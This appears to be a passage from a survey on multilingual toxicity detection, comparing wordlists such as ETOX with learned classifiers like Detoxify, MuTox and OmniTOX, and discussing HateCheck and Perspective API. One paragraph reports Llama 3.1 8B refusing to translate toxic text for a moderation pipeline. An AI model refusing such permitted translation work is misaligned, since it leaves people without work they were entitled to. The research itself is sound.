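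*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, used for a Portuguese corpus. The developers moved pages with a toxicity score above 3 out of the main corpus but published them as a separate subset. Going by the published sizes, this subset is about 1% of the whole. Anyone who thinks the classifier was wrong can put the pages back, which users of C4 couldn't do until Dodge and colleagues released the unfiltered versions.

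Developers also combine methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes an English and Chinese model, adds a classifier for sensitive content to the rules that clean its web pages. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for preparing the smaller datasets used later in training. The tool uses Detoxify for clear cases and can send uncertain ones to a large language model. Word matching is also still used as a first step that takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which concerns dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity, a keyword list cleared more than 90% of documents, and only the rest went to a classifier.

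These examples don't show what the industry as a whole does. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to say less about filtering than older ones. According to their table, the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful text.

### Filtering translation data

Developers can also use wordlists to clean the paired sentences that translation systems learn from. If an English sentence has no listed word but its supposed translation does, the pair may be a bad match, and a system trained on it may learn to add toxicity.

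Costa-jussà and colleagues tested this idea by training systems to translate from English into the same eight languages. They trained each system on four versions of its data, then counted the toxicity ETOX found in its translations. The totals below cover all eight languages.

| Sentence pairs removed from the training data | ETOX count |
|---|---|
| None | 17,080 |
| Pairs whose toxicity counts differ by more than one | 14,007 |
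| Pairs whose toxicity counts differ at all | 1,853 |
| Pairs with any toxicity on either side | 1,304 |

The first filter had little effect, and the count even rose in Basque, Persian and Traditional Chinese. This makes sense, because a pair usually needs only one toxic word to be bad. Removing every pair with unequal counts reduced the total by 89%. This is a better choice than removing all toxicity, which reduced the total only slightly further and would leave a system with no examples of how to translate an insult that is in the source.

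Translation quality hardly changed in most languages. The researchers measured it with chrF, which compares the letters of a translation with those of a human one. French was an exception, scoring 46.4 without filtering and about 63 with any of the filters. Removing a few toxic sentences is unlikely to improve translations that much, so something probably went wrong with the unfiltered French system or its reported score. French also supplied 7,168 of the 17,080 in the first row. Without French, the filter for unequal counts still reduced the total by 91%, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

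The larger problem, as with MinTox, is that the researchers measured the improvement with the same lists they had used to achieve it. A system trained without a listed word will seldom produce that word, whether or not it is an insult, so ETOX would count the loss of a harmless word as a success.

Bulgarian was not one of the eight languages, but its list includes "печка" (stove). If the filter were applied to Bulgarian, it would remove nearly every correctly translated sentence about a stove, because only the Bulgarian side would have a match, and the system might never learn the word. An average quality score over about 1,000 formal sentences would probably not reveal the gap, since few of them are likely to mention a stove.

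## How learned classifiers use the sentence, and how they compare with lists

A learned classifier can score the tenant's "My landlord is a prick" differently from the nurse's "small prick" because its input is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole sentence. Whether it does depends on how much the neighbouring words affect those numbers.

### How neighbouring words change the score

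Suppose every word had one fixed vector (a list of numbers), and a program averaged the vectors v₁, …, vₙ of the n words in a sentence. A simple classifier would multiply this average by a list of learned weights, w, to get a score:

w · (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n = (w · v₁ + … + w · vₙ) / n

On the right-hand side, each word adds a fixed amount to the total, so this is just a weighted wordlist with an entry for every word in the language. To separate "The nurse is a prick" from "The nurse gave me a prick", the program would have to score "is" as more toxic than "gave me" in every other sentence too.

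Most current classifiers avoid this by using a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Each layer then recalculates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. After enough layers, "prick" has a different vector in "is a prick" than in "gave me a prick", so the classifier can raise the score for the first and not the second.

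*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) describes a 24-layer encoder of this kind for text in 200 languages. It averages the final token vectors into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. During training, a second network, the decoder, had to translate the sentence using only that vector. Spanish has different words for "prick" meaning an injection and "prick" meaning an unpleasant person, so the decoder can translate the word correctly only if the vector contains information about which was meant. Training on translation therefore encourages the encoder to separate the senses of a word without anyone labelling them.

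Translation training should do less to make an encoder record a word's sense when the other languages combine the same senses. "Pig" can refer to an animal or insult a person in English, and so can its usual translations in Spanish, French and German. A decoder can translate the word correctly into any of these languages even if the encoder hasn't recorded which sense is meant. Many insults come from words for animals, so this could matter quite often.

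A single vector also loses detail. Duquenne and colleagues searched for the English translation of each test sentence by finding the closest embedding, and the search failed only 1.4% of the time on average. When they added decoys that differed from the right answer in a name, a number or a cause, it failed 15.2% of the time. One attempt to make the vector preserve exact wording better raised the basic error rate from 1.3% to 15.9%, because sentences with the same meaning in different languages moved apart. Losing the exact wording is a problem for toxicity detection because a rude remark and a polite one may differ mostly in wording.

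### Detoxify

Detoxify comes from Unitary, a content moderation company. Hanu and Thewlis document a multilingual version in *Detoxify*, covering English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual Transformer, on online comments that annotators had labelled for Jigsaw's public competitions. The training data for the other six languages came from machine translations of the English comments.

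On the competition's test comments, Detoxify's ROC AUC ranged from 0.89 in Italian to 0.97 in Turkish. It scored 0.92 overall, compared with 0.95 for the winning entry, which combined several models. Hanu and Thewlis warn that a comment containing swear words is likely to score as toxic regardless of its author's tone or intent, so a model that receives the whole sentence may still rely heavily on one word.

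Learned classifiers also go out of date. Detoxify's October 2026 update was mainly for compatibility with newer software. The last change its documentation lists to the multilingual model is from October 2021.

### A small network on a frozen encoder

MuTox is the name of both the set of labelled recordings in 30 languages and a classifier that Costa-jussà and colleagues trained on it. The classifier is a small network of about 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) that takes a SONAR embedding as input. It can process either a recording directly or a transcript from a speech recogniser. Separate speech encoders produce the embeddings for recordings. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), these encoders combine the parts of a recording with learned weights instead of taking a plain average.

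In March 2026, Alastruey and colleagues introduced a successor, OmniTOX, which uses a newer encoder called OmniSONAR. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training on toxicity doesn't change it. It turns a sentence into a vector e of 1,024 numbers, and OmniTOX then calculates

h₁ = ReLU(W₁e + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

ŷ = σ(W₃h₂ + b₃)

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of learned weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are learned constants. The first line reduces the 1,024 numbers to 512, the second reduces those to 128, and the third produces a single number. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network respond to combinations of features. Without it, the three lines would amount to one weighted sum of the numbers in e. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, converts the result to a score ŷ between 0 and 1.

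The first layer has 1,024 × 512 weights and 512 constants, the second has 512 × 128 weights and 128 constants, and the third has 128 weights and 1 constant. That makes 590,593 trained parameters, far fewer than the encoder has.

Training adjusts these parameters to reduce the loss

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is 1 if annotators labelled the sentence toxic and 0 if they didn't. For a toxic sentence, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, so confident mistakes are costly. With the embeddings computed in advance, training on about 60,000 examples took five minutes on one graphics processor.

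These equations don't refer to "prick" or any other specific word. If the encoder gives two senses of a word nearly the same embedding, OmniTOX will give them nearly the same score, and more training of the small network can't fully fix this. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that OmniSONAR was not trained specifically to preserve distinctions related to toxicity. Detoxify's developers could adjust the whole Transformer to the task, but a frozen encoder has the advantage of keeping its languages aligned.

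### Why two languages can be enough

An encoder's languages are aligned when a sentence and its translation have nearly the same embedding. If a network using these embeddings has learned to give an English insult a score of 0.9, it will give the Catalan translation a similar score, even if it was not trained on any Catalan examples.

Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) extended this alignment to thousands of languages in *Omnilingual SONAR*. They first trained the encoder on translations in 200 languages, along with "hard negatives", which are sentences that look like a correct translation but differ in meaning. They then trained it on 4,200 language varieties, teaching it to place each new sentence's embedding close to that of its translation in a language it already handled.

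Toxicity classifiers can work surprisingly well in languages they weren't trained on. Costa-jussà and colleagues trained one version of MuTox on only English and Spanish and tested it in the other 28 languages. Its mean AUC on transcripts was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for a version trained on all 30 languages. Alastruey and colleagues repeated the comparison with OmniSONAR embeddings and MuTox's original network design, this time including English and Spanish in the average. The mean AUC was 0.82 for the version trained on two languages and 0.85 for the version trained on all 30.

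The network also applies the standards it learned from English and Spanish to every other language. For example, the Bulgarian word "печка" (stove) is also used as a slur. If the encoder has learned only the ordinary meaning, it will place the slur near an English sentence that calls someone a stove, which a network trained on English is unlikely to score as toxic. ETOX would flag the slur. A good list probably helps most with local insults that have no English equivalent.

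### MuTox against ETOX in 30 languages

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared the classifiers using F1, which combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two. A classifier with 60% precision and 75% recall has an F1 of 0.67, while one with perfect precision and 1% recall has an F1 of 0.02. Averaged over the 30 languages, F1 was 0.19 for ETOX and 0.38 for the version of MuTox that uses transcripts. Both used transcripts from the same speech recogniser, so transcription errors affected both.

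ETOX averaged 17% precision and 35% recall. For most languages, the researchers set MuTox's threshold to give 30% precision, and its recall then averaged 58%. Going by these averages, raising ETOX's precision to 30% would improve F1 more than raising its recall to 58%, so the doubling of F1 came more from reducing false alarms than from catching more toxicity.

The averages hide very different results:

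| Language | Toxic recordings in test | ETOX precision | ETOX recall | MuTox recall, from speech | MuTox recall, from transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 486 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 67% |
| Spanish | 585 | 41% | 33% | 32% | 74% |
| German | 362 | 43% | 36% | 90% | 99% |
| Polish | 129 | 12% | 88% | 73% | 79% |
| Western Persian | 81 | 7% | 68% | 14% | 36% |
| Mandarin | 140 | 0% | 0% | 35% | 16% |
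| Urdu | 278 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 92% |

In English, Spanish and German, MuTox's threshold gave it the same precision as ETOX, so their recall can be compared directly. The English results show that a learned model doesn't always outperform a wordlist. When MuTox processed the audio directly, it caught 23% of the toxic recordings, while a wordlist caught 31%. When MuTox worked from transcripts, it caught 67%, so the weak point was apparently the encoder for English speech.

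In Polish and Persian, ETOX had higher recall than MuTox but much lower precision. The transcript version of MuTox had lower recall than ETOX in six languages: Catalan, Czech, Greek, Hungarian, Persian and Polish. The two had nearly equal F1 scores in Catalan, and in the other five languages MuTox still had a better F1 because of its higher precision.

ETOX found none of the toxic recordings in Mandarin or Urdu, or in the main Bengali test. Leaving out all three languages would raise its average F1 by only about 0.02. In Urdu, MuTox reached 85% recall from transcripts even when trained only on English and Spanish. In Mandarin, it found a fair amount of the toxicity but still missed most of it.

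MuTox with transcripts performed about as well as Detoxify, with a mean AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.76 over Detoxify's seven languages on the larger test set. Detoxify did much worse on these recordings than on Jigsaw's comments. Its Spanish AUC, for example, was 0.71 on the recordings and 0.93 on the comments. The transcripts contain errors and the recordings were labeled using a different definition of toxicity, so an AUC from one kind of text is a poor guide to performance on another.

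### How the recordings were chosen

Toxicity is rare in ordinary speech, so Costa-jussà and colleagues used existing classifiers to look for it. In English and Spanish, they used only Detoxify. In the other 28 languages, they took every recording that ETOX flagged and Detoxify scored highly. They then added up to 1,000 others that ETOX flagged, with at most 200 per list entry, and more that Detoxify scored highly. Random recordings made up the rest of each set of 4,000. For languages that Detoxify doesn't support, they ran it on the English text paired with each recording.

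As a result, the tests contain a very large number of ETOX's own matches. Judging from its precision and recall in Polish, ETOX must have flagged roughly 950 of the 1,484 test recordings, or nearly two-thirds. Since 9% of the recordings were toxic, its precision of 12% is only slightly better than choosing recordings at random.

This selection probably exaggerates ETOX's recall. Toxic recordings with a listed word had a good chance of entering the test, but those without one could enter only through Detoxify or by chance. That may be why ETOX's recall was 88% in Polish and only 31% in English, where ETOX wasn't used to select recordings. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the Polish list is nearly three times as complete as the English one.

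MuTox had a different advantage, because its training recordings came from the same sources as the test recordings and the researchers selected and labelled both sets in the same way. ETOX had no such training, and Detoxify was trained on written comments. A fairer test would use recordings from a source that MuTox was not trained on, selected without using any of the three classifiers.

Many languages also had few toxic examples, with only 38 in Bengali, 43 in Catalan and 60 in Hebrew. In Hebrew, the transcript version of MuTox caught 3% of the toxic recordings in one test set and 70% in another, so the Hebrew result is unreliable on its own. MuTox's overall advantage over ETOX is more credible, because its recall from transcripts was higher in 24 of 30 languages.

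### Is the advantage due to word senses?

None of these results measures performance on polysemous words separately. MuTox could beat a wordlist without distinguishing two senses of "prick", for example by catching threats that contain no listed word or by ignoring mild insults like "stupid".

At least some of the gain in recall comes from detecting toxic sentences that contain no listed word, rather than from telling word senses apart. ETOX caught more than 80% of the profanity but did much worse on hate speech and violent language, which often lack listed words. MuTox and Detoxify performed much more evenly across the categories. The gain in precision could come partly from distinguishing word senses, but Costa-jussà and colleagues don't separate false alarms caused by word senses from those caused by mild insults or other factors.

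To find out, researchers would have to collect sentences that use the same ambiguous words in both harmless and toxic senses, and score every classifier on them. Dinu and colleagues came close in their study of ambiguous English words in tweets, but they tested neither MuTox nor Detoxify.

*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports a controlled test of a related ability in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each pair in the test has one sentence that uses a misogynistic slur and one that condemns its use. A neutral marker replaces the slur in both, so a model can use only the surrounding words. A plain wordlist would classify exactly one sentence in each pair correctly.

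The best model in this test was consistent on 82% of the pairs, while a lexicon learned from the data scored 62.5%, so context clearly helps. But the test had only 144 items, and short cues such as "galat" ("wrong") often revealed the answer. The nurse's "small prick" contains no word of condemnation, so success on these pairs doesn't show that a model would recognise it as harmless.

### A closer look at English and Spanish

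In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) re-annotated 1,954 of the English and Spanish test recordings. Three annotators per language, all contributors to the paper, listened to each recording, judged whether it was toxic and whether it mentioned a group, such as women or Muslims, and corrected the transcript if necessary. They then reviewed their disagreements and discussed the hardest cases.

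Before this review, the annotators had agreed unanimously about toxicity on only 66% of the recordings. Afterwards, they labelled 40 recordings "Cannot say" because the answer depended on missing context, and they could not agree on another eight. In one ambiguous recording, a speaker called some people "fuckers", possibly as a joke. Others contained a reclaimed slur or a quotation. The recordings lasted between two and eight seconds, so the missing context was often just the rest of the sentence.

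Bell and colleagues compared four systems: ETOX, Detoxify, MuTox with transcripts only, and MuTox with access to the audio. They set thresholds on separate recordings so that the learned classifiers would match ETOX's precision.

ETOX had a high false positive rate, which was higher still for recordings that mentioned a group. This could be because its lists contain the names of groups, or because people use more listed words when they talk about groups, for instance when they describe abuse. MuTox with transcripts showed the same pattern. Detoxify and MuTox with audio had low false positive rates, which fell when a group was mentioned.

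On the 48 ambiguous recordings, ETOX and MuTox with transcripts flagged some, while Detoxify and MuTox with audio flagged none. Bell and colleagues' description of these flags as false positives is questionable, because if the annotators could not tell whether a recording was toxic, nobody knows whether flagging it was a mistake. Under ETOX's guidelines, a flag on "fuckers" would be correct even if the speaker was joking. With only 48 recordings, zero flags is also compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 6%.

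MuTox with audio had the lowest F1 of the four systems, below even the wordlist. This makes its low false positive rate less impressive, because a classifier can avoid false positives by flagging very little.

Bell and colleagues think audio helped because tone and emphasis provide useful context. This is plausible, but Duquenne and colleagues trained SONAR's speech encoders to reproduce the embedding of the written transcript, which doesn't record tone of voice. The encoders may still preserve some of it, but their training didn't reward this. MuTox's low false positive rate could instead come from speech embeddings that are less distinct and produce fewer high scores. Bell and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and report no significance tests.

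The speech recogniser made mistakes in 21% of the transcripts. Correcting these mistakes improved the text-based systems' F1 a little but hardly changed their false positive rates on recordings that mentioned groups. At least in English and Spanish, better transcripts won't stop ETOX from flagging harmless sentences.

### OmniTOX and the other 1,570 languages

Alastruey and colleagues tested OmniTOX on written examples from the MuTox data. They also tested OmniSONAR embeddings with MuTox's original network design to find out where the improvement came from.

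| System | Overall AUC | Mean AUC per language |
|---|---|---|
| MuTox | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| MuTox's network on OmniSONAR, trained on English and Spanish | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| MuTox's network on OmniSONAR, trained on 30 languages | 0.839 | 0.854 |
| OmniTOX | 0.845 | 0.860 |

OmniTOX's overall AUC was 0.058 higher than MuTox's. The new embeddings account for 0.052 of that, and changes to the small network contributed very little. OmniTOX was better in 28 of the 30 languages, so the improvement isn't due to a few unusual results. Its AUC still ranged from 0.66 in its worst language to 0.97 in its best.

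The overall AUC is lower than the mean of the per-language AUCs because it also compares sentences from different languages. A harmless sentence in one language may score higher than a toxic one in another, even if the classifier ranks sentences well within each language. Using a single threshold for every language would therefore be a bad idea.

Alastruey and colleagues correct for this when they use OmniTOX to look for added toxicity in translations. They take the classifier's raw score z, before σ is applied, and subtract the average raw score of harmless sentences in the same language, μ. The added toxicity of a translation is then

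Δ = (z_translation − μ_translation) − (z_source − μ_source)

The method flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the translation's toxicity score ŷ is above 0.2. This should avoid one of ETOX's problems. A correct Bulgarian translation of "The stove is hot" should have nearly the same embedding as the English sentence, so Δ should be close to zero even though "печка" is on the Bulgarian list. The method flagged at most 1.1% of the translations from each of four systems, in 207 languages. But the source sentences were harmless and unlikely to provoke toxic mistranslations, so this is weak evidence of how many such errors OmniTOX would catch.

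OmniTOX's claimed coverage is 1,600 languages, but Alastruey and colleagues tested it on labelled examples in only 30 and acknowledge that its performance in the others is unvalidated. There is some indirect evidence for the others, since Janeiro and colleagues found that OmniSONAR matches translations well in 1,560 languages. However, they measured this with the Bible, and an encoder can align Bible verses very well but still represent current slang poorly.

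### Translating first and classifying in English

Another way to classify text in a language without labelled examples is to translate it into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), also from Meta, compares this with classifying the original text in 17 languages. It uses existing human-labelled datasets, mostly from social media and online comments.

The results depended on whether a classifier for the original language had been trained on similar text. Where none had, the best combination of translator and English classifier had a higher AUC than the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages. Where one had, translation still had the higher AUC in three of seven. A moderator with a classifier built for the right language and type of text is usually better off keeping it, but few languages have one.

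The first comparison somewhat favours translation because it used the best result from each method, and translation had more attempts. The researchers could combine four translation systems with several English classifiers, while some languages had only one or two direct classifiers. This can't fully explain translation's advantage, because translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same classifier for both methods.

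A translator has to choose a sense for an ambiguous word before the classifier sees it. If the translator correctly renders "печка" as "stove" in a recipe, the English classifier should not flag it. But if the translator also uses "stove" when the word is a slur, the insult disappears. Translation can also add toxicity that was not in the original. As these errors would suggest, translation helped most in languages with plenty of training text and good translation systems, and least in the languages that most need an alternative to labelled data.

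Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, also refused to translate some of the toxic text, which left the English classifier with nothing useful to score. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. Human reviewers checked a sample of apparent refusals and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The training also improved AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of data.

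The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge toxicity directly. In six of seven languages with little data, it was less accurate than translating the text and then using an ordinary classifier. This result is reasonable for a small model released in 2024, but it shouldn't be applied to the much stronger models available in late 2026.

### Coverage claimed and coverage tested

| System | Languages covered | Languages tested in these studies | Can use the rest of the sentence |
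|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | 200 | 30 | No |
| Detoxify | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| MuTox | 200 for text, 57 for speech | 30 | Yes |
| OmniTOX | 1,600 | 30 | Yes |
| Translation, then an English classifier | Depends on the translator | 17 | Yes, if the translation preserves it |

The third column lists the same 30 languages for ETOX, MuTox and OmniTOX because all three were tested on the MuTox data. None of the studies compares translation with MuTox or OmniTOX, so it is unclear whether a moderator should choose translation or one of these classifiers when both cover the language.

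Some of the missing tests would be fairly easy to run. Alastruey and colleagues say they tested only 30 languages because they lacked labelled data, but *Translate, then Detect* uses public labelled data in seven languages outside those 30: Amharic, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu, Thai and Ukrainian. For other languages, someone would have to collect and label new examples. If 20 of 200 labelled sentences were toxic, an AUC of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 0.11 either way, which is small enough to tell a working classifier from random guessing. Labelling about 800 sentences would halve the margin.

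## When learned classifiers react to the word and not its meaning

A learned classifier receives the whole sentence, but it may learn to rely on one word if that is enough to lower its error on the labelled examples. If most of the examples containing "prick" are toxic, giving the word itself a high score removes most of the error, and the model may learn very little about harmless uses, such as a nurse describing a finger prick. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A classifier that has learned the shortcut makes the same mistakes as a wordlist, but its output doesn't show which word was responsible.

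### How a word becomes a shortcut

Suppose a forum has 100,000 comments and 1,000 of them contain "prick". The word is an insult in 300 of those and harmless in the other 700. A researcher who labels a random tenth of the comments will get about 30 toxic comments with "prick" and 70 harmless ones.

Now take a model that gives every comment containing "prick" the same score, s. If a of these comments are toxic and b are harmless, its total loss on them, by the formula used to train OmniTOX, is

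−[a log s + b log(1 − s)]

This is smallest when s = a / (a + b), which is 0.3 for the random tenth. With a threshold of 0.5, the word alone would not cause a flag.

Random samples contain few toxic comments, so researchers often look for them by keyword. Suppose a second researcher searches the forum for "prick", keeps the 300 insults as toxic examples, and adds 1,000 harmless comments chosen at random. Only about seven of the harmless comments will contain "prick".

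| Training data | Toxic, with "prick" | Harmless, with "prick" | Best single score for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the forum | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Insults found by keyword, plus random harmless comments | 300 | 7 | 0.98 |

In the second set, a model that ignored the word would score every comment at 0.23, the overall share of toxic examples (300 / 1,300). Its total loss on the 307 comments with "prick" would be 442, using natural logarithms. Scoring every comment that contains the word at 0.98 reduces this to 33. Using the context can reduce the loss by at most another 33, most of which comes from the seven harmless sentences, and a large model could memorise those instead. On the forum, the model would then flag all 1,000 uses of "prick" and be wrong about 700 of them, as would a wordlist that contains the word.

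Collecting training data by keyword search does the most damage when researchers discard the harmless matches. Davidson and colleagues kept the harmless tweets they found with Hatebase, but about 81% of their tweets were hateful or offensive, so a model could be right four times out of five by flagging everything. The recordings used to train MuTox probably did much less to encourage flagging based on the word alone. ETOX helped to select them, but only about one in six of its flags was correct on test recordings selected in the same way, so the training set must have contained many harmless recordings with a listed word.

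### Identity words and dialect

A classifier can learn to treat a word as a sign of toxicity even if the word isn't offensive. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw found in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because they named an identity. This can happen even when the training comments are sampled at random rather than found by keyword search, because people who abuse gay men often use the word "gay", while most harmless comments are about something else.

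A wordlist flags "gay" only if someone adds it, but a learned classifier can pick up the same rule without anyone choosing it. Jigsaw deserves some credit for disclosing the problem and running a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call this rare among commercial providers.

The fault persisted after the competition. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit of five commercial moderation services, using more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech that used coded language and named no group. A classifier that has learned to look for certain words should raise false alarms where those words appear and miss hate speech where they don't.

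Classifiers can also treat dialect as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective and academic classifiers disproportionately flag African American English, as the blocklist behind C4 does. Word frequency may be part of the cause, as with "gay". Alternatively, annotators who didn't know the dialect may have labelled friendly posts as toxic. A model trained on those labels would reproduce the annotators' mistakes, and adding more posts labelled the same way would not help. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can measure the disparity but can't tell which explanation is right.

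Learned classifiers can also miss offensive words. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In effect, the word was missing from its Hindi vocabulary, but unlike a gap in a wordlist, this one could not be found by opening a file.

Detoxify has some of the same faults. Besides its warning about profanity, its documentation mentions a possible bias against "already vulnerable minority groups".

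### HateCheck's contrasting sentences

An ordinary test set may not reveal that a classifier reacts only to a word, because researchers usually collect the test set in the same way as the training data. If "prick" is toxic in 98% of its uses in both, such a classifier will score very well. HateCheck, the English test suite from 2020, avoids this problem by using sentences written specifically to test classifiers.

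Its creators chose 29 kinds of test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at non-profits whose work involved online hate. They produced most of the sentences by inserting different groups or slurs into templates such as "I really can't stand [group] like you". Many kinds of test contrast with each other. For example, one uses profanity to express hatred of a group and another uses it harmlessly, so a classifier that scores only the profanity must fail one of them. The suite also has 30 sentences with harmless homonyms of slurs and 81 with reclaimed slurs.

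Early classifiers did badly on several of these tests. Perspective flagged too many reclaimed slurs. Classifiers based on BERT, an early Transformer model, made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten more languages with 36,582 sentences. Native speakers wrote the sentences and could adapt the English ones freely, and three annotators checked each sentence. The team trained a multilingual Transformer on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese and tested it, so the model had seen no hate speech examples in the other seven languages. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of harmless sentence in seven of the ten languages.

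| Language | Harmless profanity | Neutral mention of a group | Quoting hate to denounce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 61% | 44% | 10% |
| Hindi | 57% | 49% | 17% |
| French | 77% | 67% | 23% |
| German | 91% | 68% | 32% |
| Italian | 79% | 84% | 38% |
| Mandarin | 74% | 80% | 44% |
| Polish | 92% | 89% | 61% |

The model flagged more than half of the neutral Arabic sentences that named a group, and nine in ten of those that quoted hate speech to condemn it. It also misclassified most sentences that negated a hateful statement, and its accuracy on them was only 10% in Hindi. The word "not" should have changed the label, so these errors are good evidence that the model was reacting to the other words.

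The Polish results look much better partly because the model flagged less in Polish. It caught 51% of the Polish hate speech that used slurs, compared with 77% in Arabic. Similarly, in Spanish it was 99% accurate on harmless profanity but missed more than half of the hate speech that used slurs.

Röttger and colleagues left homonyms and reclaimed slurs, the most important tests for ambiguous words, out of their ten-language test suite because the English examples had no direct equivalents in most of the languages. They could have looked for ambiguous slurs in each language instead, such as the Italian "finocchio", which is a slur but also means fennel. Without such tests, the suite can show that a model overreacts to swearing, but not whether it can distinguish a slur from a harmless use of the same word.

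### Perspective API and its missing context

Perspective also scores a sentence or short text without the conversation, the speaker or the person addressed, and better training could not remove this limitation. It scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult after that point has no effect on the score. Its published documentation doesn't mention this limit.

Some newer datasets include the conversation around each comment. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labelled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments while looking at the thread each came from. Language models did better than chance at explaining what the comments implied, but still had a lot of room for improvement. The annotators also disagreed with one another, often because a comment had more than one defensible reading.

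A Perspective score is easy to misread as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset that was half toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, the odds would be 9 to 1. On a site where 2% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean odds of 9 × 2/98, or a chance of about 16%.

Jigsaw also retrained the model behind Perspective without numbering the versions. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 prompts taken from web text, which researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. Its original labels came from Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, so it must have gone from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. Rescoring another benchmark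 changed the ranking of 37 language models.

The newer version may well have been better, since some of the 10,000 prompts could have been harmless uses of offensive words that the old model had flagged by mistake. But researchers can no longer run the old version to check. With ETOX, someone who keeps a dated copy of the list and the program can reproduce every result, including the wrong ones.

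As of early December 2026, Perspective API is still running but will shut down in less than a month. It stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February, and Jigsaw isn't helping users move to another system. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but they can't test Perspective on other text.

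### What has improved in language models

The large language models that are replacing Perspective do much better on HateCheck. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

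HateCheck has been public for nearly six years, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training. The average is also a poor measure of how a model handles homonyms, because a model could get all 30 homonym sentences wrong and lose less than one percentage point of its ordinary accuracy on the 3,728 sentences.

The evidence of improvement is strongest for identity words. Wang and Song compared 96 harmless templates that were identical except for the group named. Changing the group had little effect on most models' false alarm rates. The main exception, GLM, flagged harmless sentences about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups.

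Harmless profanity also seems to cause fewer errors now. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes HIPPO, a language model trained to deal with harmful content. Its accuracy on harmless HateCheck sentences was nearly perfect in every language tested. But full training made HIPPO worse overall on the non-English tests, so it must have become worse at detecting hate. Part of its success with harmless sentences may come from flagging fewer sentences in general.

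Models also handle quotation better, though not always. MiniMax correctly classified 84% of the English sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, compared with 10% to 61% for Röttger and colleagues' model in other languages. When MiniMax was wrong, its output often identified the words as a quotation but still labelled the sentence hateful, apparently because the model gave the context too little weight.

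Slurs that also have harmless uses still cause errors. Across all of HateCheck, GLM wrongly flagged 13 of the 125 harmless sentences about Black people (10.4%), and eight of those 13 involved reclaimed slurs. Since 96 of the 125 sentences came from templates shared by every group, at most 29 can have contained reclaimed slurs, and GLM was wrong about more than a quarter of those. The models' false alarms about gay people also mostly involved reclaimed slurs and homonyms.

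Identity words can also cause a classifier to miss hate speech. Hy4 missed hate speech about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A wordlist would flag neither sentence, since they contain no offensive word.

Some of the remaining errors come from differing definitions. All four models were wrong about the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels that sentence non-hateful, but most definitions of toxicity would include it.

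A moderator can't rely on a model to report low confidence when it is wrong. MiniMax reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of its mistakes. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) likewise concludes that language models generalise well as toxicity detectors but can have poorly calibrated confidence and may misjudge local norms.

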